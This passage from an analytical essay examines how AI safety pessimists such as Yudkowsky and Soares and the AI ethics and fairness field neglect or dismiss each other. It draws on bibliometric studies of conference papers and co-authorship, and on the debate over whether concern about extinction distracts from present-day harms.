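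### The 2017 forecast

A Cornell computer scientist wrote on social media that the field's mainstream had begun to think about bad outcomes from AI, citing a Cornell course on AI's societal and ethical challenges and a labour economist's talk that drew a large, enthusiastic audience. Yudkowsky replied that he expected "ethical" discussion to do more harm than good, as a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical work that decides whether things turn out well. He added that the ethics of bridge-building is to keep the bridge from falling down and killing people, and that doing so is hard.

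Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the exchange on LessWrong as *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* on 19 October 2017 (GreaterWrong, 2017). FAccT first met four months later and the health-cost study appeared two years later, so Yudkowsky can't have been judging most of the field's work. But ProPublica's investigation, the Oakland simulation and the proofs about unequal error rates were already public.

Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant. One commenter suggested that discussing near-term ethics might make academics more open to technical safety problems. Another replied that Yudkowsky had meant the ethics of AGI, not of present-day AI. The Cornell examples fit either reading. Bensinger's explanation is broader. He writes that confusing alignment with "AI ethics" had plausibly drawn attention to "much broader (or much narrower) issues", and the narrower ones presumably include problems with present-day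 systems. The exchange is therefore good evidence that people at MIRI thought discussion of ethics competed with alignment for attention, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky thought about fairness research.

The commenter who defended him also thought that linking the two subjects could backfire, because people who dismiss existential risk sometimes offer to fix a present-day ethical issue instead, as a concession, and this does nothing to prevent extinction. Someone else predicted that ethical discussion would become politicised and leave out the technical work, because questions about bias and government spying also apply to cameras and factories.

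Yudkowsky's comparison with bridges supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Engineers do have to know how to keep a bridge up, but a bridge can also fall because its owner ignored an inspector's report. Robodebt ran for years after lawyers had identified its basic fault. Research on why officials ignore warnings is therefore also research on safety.

The forecast has not done well as a prediction either. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. They overtook ethics papers, whose share stayed between 5% and 7%. The ethical discussion clearly didn't stop technical safety research from growing, though the research might have grown even faster without it. Yudkowsky could still answer that most of the safety papers are about the wrong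 problems.

### Problems on which researchers can appear to succeed

In point 38 of the lethalities list, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. If they can get funding that way, he argues, they have little reason to try something harder and fail. He adds that the field can't recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

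He is criticizing AI safety researchers, but if he thinks so little of people who work on his own subject, he is unlikely to expect more from AI ethics researchers.

Silva's figures partly support him. Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Deception by models, control of untrusted models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28 of 2,182 papers. Companies publish some of that work in their own reports, so the conference count is too low. Interpretability is an odd example of an easy problem, since Yudkowsky thinks people's inability to read a model's thoughts is one of the main dangers.

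Yudkowsky's charge does fit some fairness research. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that two popular methods of removing gender bias had mostly hidden it, a clear case of apparent success. But they were bias researchers themselves, and exposing the failure earned them a publication. Fairness researchers also proved that some of their own goals were incompatible. Because the field rewards people for showing that its remedies don't work, it has some ability to recognise progress.

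It helps that researchers can often check their results. When the maker of the hospital software changed its label, researchers could measure how much of the bias had gone. Yudkowsky would say that nobody can check a superintelligent system this way, and he may be right, but that concerns how hard the problem is rather than the researchers' motives. Someone has to read a paper to judge whether its findings are wrong or irrelevant, because the researchers' reasons for choosing the problem can't show either.

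### The book's position on other harms

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares responds to people who think he should talk about more familiar problems instead of extinction, such as job losses, terrorists who use ChatGPT to make biological weapons, and the water used to cool data centres. He thinks this would be dishonest and would probably backfire. In his experience, elected officials respond better to the direct argument. He adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence. These reasons concern how to campaign, and they would hold even if the research on other harms were excellent.

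One of his reasons applies to the research. He writes that the solutions that make sense for superintelligence are "quite different" from those for deepfakes or even bioterrorism. He grants that there "isn't zero overlap" and that the other issues are real, but he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to respond adequately to superintelligence without addressing it directly.

Soares is right about many remedies. A better measure of patients' needs won't stop a company from building a superintelligent AI, and neither will a law against deepfakes. However, his examples make the two kinds of problem look more different than they are. A deepfake or a biological attack involves an AI doing what somebody wants, and water use results from running the computers. None of these examples involves a system that does well on the wrong objective, or an institution that leaves a known error in place. He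 doesn't mention bias or fairness. The pessimists do discuss chatbot-linked psychosis elsewhere, but as evidence about how training goes wrong.

The overlap is probably largest in research on accountability. MIRI wants a halt to AI development, and a halt would need inspectors who, unlike the Dutch ombudsman, could shut down a project against its owners' wishes.

### How rarely the fields refer to each other

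Pessimists are not the only ones who say little about ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers to see how the fields of AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other. The 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of two similar conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to July 2025. AI safety has no such conference, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers.

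A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read every paper whose full text was available and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions. The integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. The researchers treated a 3 or 4 as high and sorted the papers into four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
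|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96% | 95% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Overall, 95.4% of the classified papers were disengaged, a label that covers both papers that cite the other field in passing and papers that never refer to it. Those that never refer to it made up 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Much of this must be ordinary specialisation, since someone who writes about robots exploring safely has no particular reason to discuss hiring software.

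Outright rejection was rare on both sides, at 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, but the difference is statistically significant. Safety papers were also more likely to combine the two fields' concerns. The bridging category contained 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers. Thirteen of the safety papers dealt with the knowledge and legal authority that public oversight needs, compared with one of the ethics papers. Some safety researchers are therefore already working on the overlap that Soares mentions only briefly.

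The method has weaknesses. The researchers checked the scores of 272 papers: 172 that the model had first placed in the rarer categories and 100 random disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the check was no longer independent.

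The random sample was also small. If the model was wrong about 2% of the papers it labelled disengaged, about 67 more papers belong in the other categories, which together contain only 163. Disengaged papers would still make up more than 93% of the total, so the main finding is fairly safe, but the comparisons between the rare categories are less reliable.

None of these figures measures the pessimists in particular. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss what happens on forums such as LessWrong, where the pessimists publish much of their work. Even if the 1,780 safety papers include some from MIRI, an average over so many university and company researchers is weak evidence about a small group that thinks most of those researchers are making no progress. Still, the figures are a reason to be cautious about blaming the pessimists' silence on their beliefs, since researchers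 who don't share those beliefs are mostly silent too.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the same separation in co-authorship. Their December 2025 study covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They also picked pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher and found that 16.9% were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

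The separation between the fields is real, but the study overstates how fragile the links are. It reports that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration reflects a few people who write papers with many others. The study also classified 51% of these repeat authors as mixed, because their papers used terms from both fields. It left out preprints and forum posts, so it provides even less evidence about the pessimists.

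### What definitions of safety leave out

The pessimists also openly defined their subject in a way that left this research out, which can make people lose sight of it. In a post about a neglected kind of alignment problem, MIRI (2023) used "AI notkilleveryoneism" as another word for alignment, and Yudkowsky's list has a similar definition. With this name they were at least honest about their focus, and they avoided arguments over whether a biased loan decision counts as misalignment. But a definition can't show that two problems have different causes. If the same flaw in training produced both a biased lending system and a deceptive agent, someone who sorted problems by the number of deaths would put them in different categories and might never compare them.

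Silva examined what a narrow definition of AI safety excludes from the wider field, using the definition that dominates AI companies' safety frameworks, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva used a language model to read each paper's title and abstract. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

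These results depend partly on the classification instructions, which put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics category. Silva admits that this makes the finding about race partly true by construction. Under the instructions, catastrophic risk alone also did not count as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be among the 89% classified as mentioning no such harm.

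Another result depends less on the categories. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. The others include studies that found that training models to be less toxic, or better aligned, had harmed speakers of African American English. This harm is a side effect of safety work, and a safety researcher who reads only safety papers won't learn about it.

Silva argues that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe it is, and connects this to the safety movement's intellectual roots in eugenics. The counts are evidence of what the definition leaves out, but not of why people adopted it. Human extinction would kill Black people too, and someone who ranked harms only by the number of deaths would draw much the same line. The exclusion still has practical effects. Most of the leading companies' frameworks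 have no threshold at which evidence of discrimination requires the company to act.

### Ethics researchers and the charge of distraction

Many ethics researchers gave the pessimists' arguments just as little attention, and some wanted the public to hear less about them. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Bristow and colleagues describe the reaction of researchers who thought the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

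Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, who called it "just science fiction". He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, although he had expected them from both. He discloses that his own sympathies are mostly with safety.

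His finding fits the higher rate of outright rejection in ethics papers. But the pessimists lost little by ignoring fairness research, while many ethics researchers believed they were losing money and political attention to the safety movement. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety. Bristow and colleagues also record complaints that safety researchers disregarded ethics researchers' expertise and dismissed their concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". In 2017, Yudkowsky had accused the ethics side of being the distraction.

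Careless quotation has made relations worse. Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought AI replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that those problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström criticises Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres for leaving the second part out of a 2024 paper, and Silva leaves it out too. Anyone who saw only the shortened version would think Hinton had no interest in bias.

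Some ethics researchers have substantive reasons for rejecting the comparison, such as Raji's evidence that many AI products don't work. Gebru and Torres instead criticize the movement's history and trace its ideas to eugenics and several futurist movements. That history may help explain who took up the idea of superintelligence and why, but it can't show whether people could control such a system. Like point 38 when someone uses it to dismiss a whole field, the argument explains why people hold a view without showing that the view is wrong.

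### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Both versions of the distraction charge assume that one subject gains attention only at the other's expense. Häggström points out that total attention can also grow. Suppose a legislature spends ten hours a month on AI, all of it on present harms. If warnings about extinction take up four of those hours, six remain for present harms. But if the warnings persuade members to spend 24 hours on AI, divided equally between the two subjects, present harms get 12.

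He describes an experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people first exposed to AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. He also cites Grunewald's analysis of what happened after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023. Online search interest in ethics advocates and organisations generally held steady or rose, and large foundations continued to fund them. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak on its own, and found that interest in copyright may have declined.

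People in an experiment can express support without giving anything up, and neither study shows whether legislators passed weaker laws on present harms than they otherwise would have. Still, the evidence is against a simple trade-off. The number of ethics papers in Silva's sample also nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, even as safety research grew much faster. Testing Yudkowsky's version of the charge would require the opposite experiment, in which people hear about biased software and then say how much they worry about losing control of AI.

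### Arguments and habits

The claim that superintelligence needs different remedies is persuasive for most technical fixes but weak for accountability. The narrow definition of alignment is also defensible as a way to set priorities, but it is not evidence that the failures have nothing in common.

The 2017 forecast also began as an argument, because events could prove it wrong. Anyone who still relies on it has to explain why technical safety research grew so quickly alongside the ethical discussion. Point 38 is a reasonable warning about incentives, but it becomes a habit of mind when people use it to dismiss papers without reading them. Yudkowsky encourages that habit in point 39, where he looks for people who noticed the lethal difficulties without anyone else's help. People with this habit have little reason to look for ideas in another field.

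Publishing on a forum makes the habit of overlooking this research easier to keep, because no reviewer insists on a search for related work. No pessimist in these texts describes a particular fairness study and explains why it changes nothing. The lethalities list cites little research from any field, but it still omits evidence that would have helped Yudkowsky, such as Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, which supported his point 27. The pessimists' reasons for setting ethics research aside don't justify omitting that evidence.
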